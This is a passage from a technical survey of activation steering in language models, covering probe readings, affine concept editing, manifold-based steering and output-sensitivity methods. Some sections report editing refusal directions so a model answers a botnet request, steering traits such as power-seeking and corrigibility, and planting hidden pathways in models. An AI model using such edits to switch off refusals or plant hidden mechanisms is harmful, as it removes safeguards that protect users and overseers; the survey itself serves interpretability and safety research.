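For probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the required scores are about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Each extra nine therefore requires another push of roughly the same size, although the probability hardly changes. LiSeCo and MERA, covered in later sections, both place limits of this kind on a probe's output.

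A probability depends on how confident training has made the probe, even though it looks easier to interpret than a projection. Doubling both w and b changes neither the ranking of activations nor the boundary between "absent" and "present". But it halves the distance from that boundary to the activations that score 0.9, so a controller with a target of 0.9 stops sooner.

The target can also be an angle. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, divide an activation into its length r and its direction. Their concept score c is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept direction s. To bring the score to a target γ by adding a multiple of s, the amount has to be

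a = r·(γ·√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For s = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), h has length 5 and a score of 0.6. A push of 2.33 moves h to (5.33, 4) and raises the score to the target, γ = 0.8. An activation pointing the same way but twice as long needs twice the push, so under an angle target the push scales with the activation's length. This matters most for Gemma-2-9B, where lengths at the steered layer varied by about 53% around their mean, compared with 8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

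Probes seem to rely mainly on an activation's direction rather than its length. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes did almost as well when every activation was rescaled to length 1. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 81.6% on the original activations, 81.1% on the rescaled ones and 53.8% using length alone.

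Two activations with the same score can lead to very different text. Spherical steering rotates the activation to the target angle without changing its length, turning (3, 4) into (4, 3). The additive method reaches the same angle at (5.33, 4). With strong steering, rotation produced much higher perplexity than addition. At γ = 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while task scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. A controller that measures only the angle would report zero error in all these cases.

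### The problem of the zero point

A projection measures distance from the origin of activation space, the vector whose entries are all 0. Unlike the agreed zero on a thermostat's scale, the origin doesn't necessarily mark the point where the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that typical activations are often far from the origin, and that most behaviours are usually present to some degree.

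This is a problem for a target of λ·μ, which uses a difference between two readings as a position on the scale. Suppose the average activation without the concept projects to 5 and the average with it to 7. The gap μ is 2, so λ = 1 gives a target of 2, which lies below both groups. An input without the concept that reads 5 has an error of 2 − 5 = −3, so the controller pushes it further from the group it should join. The table shows three layers with the same gap and therefore the same target.

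| Mean without the concept | Mean with the concept | Target at λ = 1 | λ that would reach the mean with the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| −7 | −5 | 2 | −2.5 |

Directional ablation, which sets the projection to 0, has the same problem. In the first row of the table, 0 is halfway between the groups. In the second, it lies beyond the group without the concept, so ablation overshoots. In the third, it lies beyond the group with the concept, so an edit meant to remove the concept would move the activation past that group.

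Angles have the same problem because they are also measured from the origin. If both groups in the second row also have a component of 20 perpendicular to the concept direction, their cosines are 0.24 and 0.33. A target cosine of 0.1 would weaken the concept in both. The assumption is still in use. *IDEEA* (2026), which picks a steering direction to suit each input, explicitly treats the origin as "no meaning".

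A defender of A-LQR could reply that operators try several values of λ and keep the one that gives the best text, so a badly placed zero only changes which value they choose. Skifstad and colleagues report such a sweep on highly toxic prompts. On Gemma2-2B, the toxic share was 33.2% without steering and fell to 19.2%, 12.4%, 6.9%, 2.4% and 1.0% as λ rose from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. If the target had been below both groups at most layers, small values of λ should have made the text more toxic. The worst case in the example therefore doesn't seem to arise for toxicity in this model, and the other five models in the sweep show the same steady fall.

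Even after tuning, a single λ has to serve every layer, and no one value could suit all three rows of the table. The chosen λ is also a poor guide to how much of the concept will appear. When Skifstad's group steered towards football and church at once with λ = 1 for both, football appeared in 61% of the texts and church in 18%. Operators therefore have to tune λ again for each concept, and they set the target by judging the finished text.

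A more direct solution is to measure from a reference point. The affine concept editing of Marshall and colleagues uses the average activation without the behaviour, μ₋. With r = μ₊ − μ₋ and proj(x) for the part of a vector x that lies along r, the edit is

h' = h − proj(h) + proj(μ₋) + a·r

The first two terms remove the activation's component along r, the third adds back the typical amount for the group without the behaviour, and the last adds a chosen multiple of the gap. In the example, a = 0 sets the reading to 5 and a = 1 sets it to 7, whatever it was before. This is the same minimum-norm edit, with a target that is easy to interpret.

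Marshall's group tested the method on refusal in ten models, including Llama 3 70B. They wanted a = 1 to produce a refusal and a = 0 an answer, whether or not the request was harmful. In their examples from Llama 3 8B, plain addition failed because the model refused to help build a botnet at both settings. With affine editing, it refused that request and a harmless one about changing careers at a = 1, and answered both at a = 0. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a model with a different architecture, ablation to zero produced gibberish, while affine editing at a = 0 produced coherent text. *COSMIC* (2025), a later method for finding refusal directions, uses affine editing as one of its two ways of applying them.

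For Llama 3 8B, however, harmful and harmless prompts behaved almost alike only at about a = −0.5 and a = 1.5, beyond the averages of the two groups. Setting a to 0 or 1 gave all prompts the same reading at the edited layer, but the chance of a refusal still depended on the prompt. Marshall's group suggests that the direction may be flawed or that removing one component does not erase all the information about refusal. Choosing the zero point well corrects only errors in the reading that are the same for every prompt.

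Some of the other targets avoid the zero-point problem without any special step. Adding a constant to every projection moves a percentile of the observed projections by the same amount, so a floor set at a percentile, such as Lu's, keeps its position relative to them. A probe's constant b similarly accounts for the offset, because training chooses it to put the boundary between the two groups.

### A reading taken from movement

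The controller for robot models that Babu and colleagues built has no zero-point problem, because it takes its error from the arm's movement and not from activations. Besides height, the group steered speed, with a target of 30 cm/s. The PID rule turns the error into one number,

4.0·(current error) + 0.5·(sum of errors) + 1.0·(change in error)

and limits it to between 0 and 20. That number then replaces the activations of ten neurons in the feed-forward blocks whose output is associated with words such as "up" and "forward". The loop therefore reads in the physical world and writes inside the model.

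Babu's group had a good reason to look outside the model: the robot model computes each action from the current observation alone, but speed depends on how the arm's position changes between observations. A probe on a single pass through the network could at best detect something that correlates with speed.

The group also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for faster or higher movement and for completing the task. Unlike the first, this controller receives the activations of the ten neurons as input, along with its own previous output and the elapsed time. But the reward that defines success still comes from the measured movement.

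As with height, an accurate reading did not ensure control. In the main speed tests, the strongest fixed push cut task completion from about 71% to under 2%, while completion under the PID controller was 72.5%. But averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm moved at 14.3 cm/s under PID control and 14.2 cm/s without steering, both less than half the target speed. The controllers had more effect on a second set of pick-and-place tasks, where the average speed rose from 16.9 cm/s to 18.9 cm/s with PID and 21.4 cm/s with the learned controller. Task completion was also higher with either controller than without steering.

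## Third view: the error is the distance from a state the model reaches unaided

A controller can bring a reading exactly to its target and still leave the activation in a state the model never reaches unaided. Suppose a model's activations for a family of related concepts lie on a half circle of radius 1, running from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0), and a probe reads the first coordinate. An activation starts at (−1, 0) and the target reading is 0. The shortest edit that reaches the target adds (1, 0), which moves the activation to (0, 0) and makes the measured error 0. But the only activation on the half circle with that reading is (0, 1), which is 1 unit away from the edited activation.

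On the third view, that remaining unit is the error. The target is a whole activation that the model produces without steering, and the path to it should pass through other such activations. The reasoning is that natural activations fill only a small, curved part of activation space, called a manifold (a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent). Training prepared the later layers for inputs from that part, so their response to anything else is hard to predict. *Why Steering Works* (2026) accordingly assumes that the further steering moves an activation from the manifold, the more the model's general ability declines.

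*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space. A curve drawn through averages of those points also consists almost entirely of activations that no prompt produces. Whether steering adds a vector or follows such a curve, "on the manifold" can only mean close to activations that prompts produce, within a distance the researcher has to choose.

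### Curves through weekdays, months, letters and ages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this view on concepts with a known order. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They took the last token's activations after layer 28, kept the 64 main directions of variation, and averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gives seven points for weekdays. They then joined the points in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every point. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

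They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens combined. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability falls on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs form a loop too. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

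To steer from Tuesday to Friday, the group replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path and recorded the outputs. On the curved path, the probability moved through Wednesday and Thursday in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, because the line cuts across the inside of the loop. Each output p was scored by its distance from the nearest point q on the output curve,

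d = −log Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The first two columns of results give the sum over the 50 points.

| Task | Output distance, straight path | Output distance, curved path | Fit of recovered path to curve (R²) | Fit of straight line to curve (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
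| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path reduces the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average. Since the scores are sums, the absolute difference is small for weekdays. The typical overlap Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ) with a natural output is about 0.98 on the straight path and 0.99 on the curved one. The difference matters more for ages, where the overlap is about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curved one.

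The last two columns come from a test in the opposite direction. The group chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The activations they found were closer to the activation curve than the line was, although the search objective didn't include that curve. This is the best evidence in the study that the curve matters to the later layers and isn't just a convenient description of the data.

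The comparison of steering paths is weaker because the two methods replace different parts of the activation. Curved steering changes only the 64 main directions and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering overwrites the whole activation. Some of the unnatural output on the straight path may come from overwriting the rest. Layer 28 is also late in a 32-layer model, where an activation already largely determines the next token, so a close match between activations and outputs is less surprising than it would be in a middle layer.

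Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern on a 5 × 5 grid of words that the model learned from its prompt, and in a small video model that predicts a car's position. In all these cases the concept is also the answer, and its order is known in advance. The researchers list refusal and sycophancy as untested, and it isn't obvious what the points on a curve of refusal would be. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes part of the difficulty by learning the manifold from unlabelled data, but it still measures success by distance from an output curve fitted to known concepts.

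### A correct mean with the wrong spread

The half-circle example has a close counterpart in a real model. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number matched that distribution, so the group could read the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation directly from its output. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curve.

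The group then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they used ordinary difference-of-means steering, adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, the spread became much too wide as the output mean approached 500. Following a spline through the averages moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation near 100. A controller that measured only the mean would have registered success in both cases. The group shows this result in plots, without a score.

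However, the model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's output mean adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. A straight push may therefore move activations off the curve for a standard deviation of 100 but keep them close to states the model reaches naturally when it is uncertain. Whether an edit counts as unnatural depends on which natural states the researcher included when fitting the curve.

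Curvature affects reading as well as steering. Linear probes trained to tell the nine means apart were 87% to 99% accurate, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, and its accuracy fell with distance. Steering along the difference between two probes' weights also widened the spread. Sarfati and colleagues got better results by gradually changing the probe direction along the way, but only between about 300 and 500.

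### Curved steering for behavioural traits

Traits such as power-seeking have no natural order to fit a spline through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses polynomial kernel PCA, which describes each activation by coordinates built from products of its entries. Such coordinates can straighten a curve. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes a straight line when plotted with x² and y² as the axes. The method moves the activation in a straight line in the new coordinates, converts the result approximately back to an activation, and adds back the part of the original activation that the coordinates didn't capture.

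In an artificial test, the group placed two classes of points on spheres in a 512-dimensional space and varied the curvature. The two methods performed about equally on gently curved spheres, but on strongly curved ones straight steering left points about three times as far from the surface as Curveball did. Results on two small language models were more mixed. The first four rows of the table show the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows show the rise in a judge model's score out of 100.

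| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
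| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than straight steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Its advantage was clearest on multiple-choice questions, but straight steering was far better at making the Llama model rude or funny. These scores measure how far behaviour moved, not how natural the result was. The gains also may not come from curvature, because converting back to ordinary coordinates gives each activation a push of its own size and direction, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that adapting the push to the input helps by itself.

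Raval and colleagues also report a direct measure of curvature, but it is hard to interpret. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code and reconstruct it, and divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the codes. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean the surface is flat, but as defined, the numerator is in units of activation space and the denominator is in units of the code. If the network stretched a flat space by a factor of 3, the ratio would be 3.

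*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers more convincing support on ordinary text. It steers in the usual way, then uses a diffusion model trained on natural activations to move the result back towards them. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this correction gave more fluent text at the same concept strength. The steering step is unchanged, so the improvement suggests that distance from natural activations makes text less fluent.

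### An edit that the model goes on to use

If steering works by moving the model to a state it reaches unaided, the later layers should treat that state as they normally would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a task to test this prediction. The model reads a series of moves and tracks a state. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. Two sets of rules, the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈, update the hidden bit differently. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move.

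They then edited the activation of the token that records the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28, and left the written token as it was. If s is the current state and s̃ the same state with the hidden bit flipped, the edit is

h' = h + P·(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

where μ is the average activation in a state and P keeps only the part that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace, which the researchers call the register. Suppose the next move is m. A model that now works from the edited state should give the hidden bit of m(s̃), and one that ignores the edit should give that of m(s).

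On test items where these answers differ, the model followed the edited state 80% of the time under Q₈ and 91% under D₈. With edits of the same rank in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time. Changing the next move changed the model's answer accordingly, so a push towards a fixed answer could not explain the result. Another control inserted an activation from a real run whose own next step conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time under Q₈ and 90% under D₈. Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, followed the edited state 93% of the time under Q₈ and 94% under D₈.

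This result fits the third view, because the edit is the unscaled difference between two averages of natural activations, and the model carries on from the new state. Replacing the whole activation with the other state's average worked no better. But the result depended on training. The original Qwen model and a version trained to give only final answers both stayed at chance in this test, even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly in each.

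### A natural target that had almost no effect

Shih and colleagues then tested whether a common kind of steering works the same way. A function vector is a steering vector made by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. On the Q₈ task, one function vector produced the desired next state in 64% of test cases, not far below the register edit's 80%. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the register.

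In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a query. A shuffled version paired the same answers with the wrong inputs, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The starting point is the last token's activation on the shuffled prompt, and the natural target is its activation on the correct prompt.

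The score is the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. The researchers divided it by the gain from a reference edit, which inserts the natural target at the chosen layer and every later layer. They tested 64 new prompts per model.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural target at all remaining layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
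| Natural target at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector reduced to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Transplanting the natural target at one layer produced less than 2% of the reference gain in either model. The function vectors produced 54% and 82% of it, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. When scaled down to that length, they had almost no effect.

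Distance to the natural target predicts success badly here. In Qwen, the typical shuffled activation starts 2.74 from its target, and the function vector has a length of 210.8. Even if the vector pointed straight at the target, adding it would leave the activation about 208 past the target, roughly 76 times as far away as it started. A controller that minimised this distance would choose the transplant, which brings the error to exactly 0 but has almost no effect, and would reject the function vector, which works. A small distance to the natural target was therefore not necessary for success, and at a single layer it was not sufficient either.

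The two models differ in why the large push works. In Llama, only the task's own vector had a clear positive effect, so its direction matters. In Qwen, the vector for a different task did slightly better than the task's own vector, which suggests that much of the effect comes from a large push in any of several directions.

### What holders of the view can reply

Shih's group chose one task, layer and strength per model because steering worked well there, and edited only the last token of the prompt. The results therefore show that successful steering can miss the natural target, but not how often it does. They also concern function vectors, and may not carry over to directions for traits such as truthfulness. "Unnatural" here means only that the push is large compared with the change between two matched prompts. The researchers did not measure how far the steered activation lies from natural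 activations in general, and they say their result doesn't conflict with useful steering geometry.

A defender of this view could answer that the transplant failed because it supplied only part of the natural state. The edits came early, at layers 7 and 8, and later attention blocks could still read the shuffled examples from every earlier token. The relevant state may be spread over several tokens or form only in later layers. Inserting the natural target at all remaining layers produced the right answer on every prompt, but this is weak support because the insertion after the last layer alone determines the model's next-token probabilities. The register edit is better support because it worked at one token with 16 layers remaining.

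Another reply is that a large push may start outside the natural set but lead the model into it at a later layer. The researchers tested one version of this idea by adding the function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it again later. If the model had already turned the push into a task state of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, it disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. An early conversion therefore looks unlikely, though the test doesn't show what the later layers do with the push.

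A weaker version of the view requires steering to reach only the right region. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations for different languages fall into separate basins. Its method sets the steering strength for each input so that the edited activation lands in one of them. An edit can therefore miss the matched activation and still land in a basin, although nobody has checked whether the function vectors did.

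Finally, natural activations might matter for how the model reaches an answer, even when it can reach that answer without them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations, such as changes in directions that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. If distance from natural activations distinguished the pernicious cases from the harmless ones, it would still be a useful error to measure.

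*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, but some edits activated them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful edits had depended on them. Distance from the nearest natural activation at the edited layer did not reliably identify these edits. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that relied on a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. On subject–verb agreement, its AUROC never exceeded 0.62.

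A check further downstream worked much better. Liu and Chen kept the neurons after the edit within their ranges from natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of activations was unusual, the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

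## Fourth view: the error is measured in what the model outputs

Two activations can lie far apart and still give the same probabilities for the next token. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* argues that the distance used for steering should be zero between two such activations, because activations matter only through the outputs they produce.

In the fourth view, the operator specifies an output, such as a 50% chance that the next word belongs to a refusal, and the error is the gap between that figure and what the model currently predicts. The derivatives of this error with respect to the activation show which changes to it would close the gap. On this view, a concept direction is useful only if moving the activation along it does the same. This fits the function vectors of the previous section, which produced the right answer even though they went far past the natural target.

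### From the output back to the activation

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva start with a list of tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. They define the expression of the concept as the total probability of those tokens, r·p, where p holds the probability of every token in the vocabulary and r is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for the rest.

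They then ask how much a small edit v changes this total. The layers after the edit turn the activation into logits, one score per token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If J is the Jacobian of those layers, the edit changes the logits by about u = Jv. Raising every logit equally has no effect, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, ū = Σ pᵢ·uᵢ:

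Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ·(uᵢ − ū)

Adding this up over the tokens on the list gives the covariance of r and u, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

r·Δp ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Capacity, σ_p(Jv), measures how much the edit changes the output. It is zero if the later layers cancel the edit or if all the logits shift by the same amount.

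Responsiveness, σ_p(r), depends on the context, not the edit. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the tokens on the list. It is highest, at 0.5, when P is one half, and falls to about 0.03 when P is 0.001. A concept's probability is therefore hard to raise much when it is already close to 0 or 1.

Alignment, Corr_p(r, Jv), lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the edit favours tokens on the list over the others.

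Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the concept is refusal, with only "cannot" on the list. Two edits change the logits as follows.

| Token | Probability | On the list (r) | Logit change, edit A | Logit change, edit B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cannot" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Sure" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "The" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under edit A, the average logit change is 0.2×0.3 + 0.5×0 + 0.3×0.1 = 0.09. The covariance is 0.2×(0.3 − 0.09) = 0.042, so the probability of "cannot" should rise by about 4 percentage points. Under edit B, the average is 0.17 and the covariance is 0.2×(0.1 − 0.17) = −0.014. The exact changes in probability are +0.045 for A and −0.015 for B.

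| Factor | Edit A | Edit B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 0.114 | 0.135 |
| Responsiveness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alignment | 0.92 | −0.26 |
| Product | 0.042 | −0.014 |

Edit B raises the logit of "cannot" but makes the word less likely, because it raises the logit of "Sure" more. Edit B also has the larger capacity, so the size of an edit's overall effect doesn't show whether the edit helps.

### How much each factor limits steering

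Shafran and Geva tested four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on 50 concepts, at five depths in each model. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 sentence openings such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. The token lists, the differences of means and the linear probes all came from these texts.

To study capacity, they used the matrix

G = Jᵀ·F·J, with F = diag(p) − p·pᵀ

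The squared capacity of a direction v is v·Gv, and an edit of strength a should cause a KL divergence of about ½a²·(v·Gv). Predicted and observed values agreed closely for 64 random directions at 14 strengths. The sensitivity was very concentrated. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G, the effective number of directions is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals 10 if ten directions share the sensitivity equally. The median effective number was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions.

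Most directions therefore have little effect on the output, including many that a classifier can use to detect something. Differences of means had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes, and the probes had 37.6% more than random directions.

To assess responsiveness, the researchers looked at which tokens gained probability under steering that kept the text fairly fluent. About 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already among the top 2.5% before steering, and the same was true of random directions. The top 2.5% is a broad group, amounting to 2,500 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. But the result does suggest that steering mostly raises the probability of continuations that the context already supports.

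Alignment varied greatly with context. For each concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the locally best direction in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, a concept's best directions in different texts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction taken from one text and applied in another kept less than a tenth of the local direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

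Even within one prompt, the effect of an edit depends on which token is edited. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed one token at a time along the direction for green. The final token had the highest capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large when pushing at "green", seven tokens earlier, as when pushing at the final token.

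In the main test, the researchers steered one of the last eight tokens in each of 16,000 passages of web text. They sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the gain in concept expression by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could turn the gain into a loss. When all three were low, steering had practically no effect.

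Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because the estimated effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment also shows that the estimate holds for real edits and that the unfavourable cases are common, with exactly one factor low in 26% to 31% of the sorted cases. But the test uses the same token lists to calculate the factors and to measure the result, so it can't show that the text expressed the concept.

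### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

A steering experiment with a separate judge provides that check. Shafran and Geva averaged G over the training texts for a concept, counting effects on the current prediction and up to seven later ones, and kept the 128 most sensitive directions. They then trained a linear probe as usual, but after every step they projected its weights back into the subspace spanned by those directions. They call the result a causal probe.

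Each model continued 16 neutral sentence openings while the researchers steered every new token. A judge model scored the text for the concept and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

| Model | Effective number of sensitive directions (median) | Median improvement of causal over ordinary probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 | 118% |
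| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.3 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 17% |

The restriction lowered median detection accuracy only slightly, from 93.8% for ordinary probes to 90.4%. An ordinary probe therefore puts part of its weight on directions that help it classify texts but hardly affect what the model writes. The two models with the most concentrated sensitivity also gained the most, as one would expect, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

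Causal probes improved on a weak baseline, but they often did only about as well as the difference of means, which needs no Jacobians. These results support the explanation of why probes steer poorly more than they support causal probes as the new best steering method. A later section compares read and write directions in detail.

### Why straight-line steering disturbs other outputs

Steering should promote the right tokens without changing the relative probabilities of the others. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) show in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* why adding a probe's weights often fails to do this. They study the final activation λ, where the logit of each token y is the dot product of λ with the token's output vector γ_y.

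Suppose, for example, that the text so far is "He is my" and the possible next words are "father", "mother" and "friend", with output vectors (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first entry of λ is then half the log-odds of "mother" against "father", so it is a perfect reading of the concept "female rather than male". It starts at −2.27, and the operator wants it to be 0, which would make the two words equally likely.

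| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before steering | 94% | 1% | 5% | −2.27 |
| Straight-line steering | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Dual steering | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0 |

Straight-line steering adds 2.27 to the first entry of λ. Before normalisation, this divides the weight of "father" by almost 10 and multiplies the weight of "mother" by the same factor, while "friend" keeps its weight. Since "father" had most of the probability, the total weight shrinks, and the share of "friend" rises from 5% to 20%.

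Dual steering moves the average output vector, φ = Σ p_y·γ_y, in a straight line along the probe's weights, instead of moving λ that way. In the example, φ is (P(mother) − P(father), P(friend)), so a move along the first coordinate doesn't change the probability of "friend". To move φ this way, the edit to λ has to raise its first entry by 2.27 and lower its second by 1.59. Both methods reduce the measured error to zero.

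In a real model, dual steering takes many small steps Δλ, each of which solves

Cov_p(γ)·Δλ = ε·β

where β is the vector of probe weights, ε is the step size and Cov_p(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors under the current prediction. This equation may have no solution. If only "father" and "uncle" have any real probability, the covariance contains no direction that leads from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance, which makes the first steps spread the probability over more words.

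Dual steering provably finds the activation whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original, among all activations with the desired reading. If the output distribution splits cleanly into a choice within word pairs and everything else, dual steering also provably disturbs the off-target part of the output least.

The second result also assumes that the probability of the concept depends only on the probe's reading, through the usual logistic formula, for every possible λ, including those that steering creates. Park and colleagues call this assumption stringent and show that it fails in practice. Activations on the dual steering path usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same reading. The reading therefore overstated the concept, which is a sensor error that the theorem's assumption rules out.

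The experiments used the final layer of Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2. One experiment steered Gemma towards third-person verbs after the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Straight-line steering moved much of the probability to the word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Dual steering also generally preserved the off-target distribution better. However, straight-line steering did nearly as well for several concepts when the direction was an ordinary difference of means.

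### Sensitivity as a cost

Most steering takes place well before the final layer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the same reasoning to earlier layers by using the Jacobian. Their cost matrix is the matrix G that Shafran and Geva use for capacity. If q is the direction in which the concept score rises fastest, the cheapest edit that changes the score by ρ is

x = (ρ/(q·G⁺q))·G⁺q

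where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which acts as an inverse where one exists. If G is the identity matrix, so that every direction costs the same, this becomes the minimum-norm edit of the second view.

Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form and compared methods at equal concept probability. The median off-target KL divergence of five standard methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times that of FishBack on GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. To isolate the effect of the matrix G, they replaced it with the identity matrix and kept the rest of the procedure the same. This multiplied the divergence by 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 on the three models. This advantage was no longer significant in the deepest layers they tested on the two larger models.

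Shafran and Geva look for directions with high capacity, while Wang's group tries to keep the same quantity low. These aims are compatible under the decomposition because responsiveness is fixed for a given context and a given gain in the concept, so an edit with better alignment needs less capacity. Shafran and Geva's formula for the locally best direction has the same form as FishBack's, with a different concept score in place of q.

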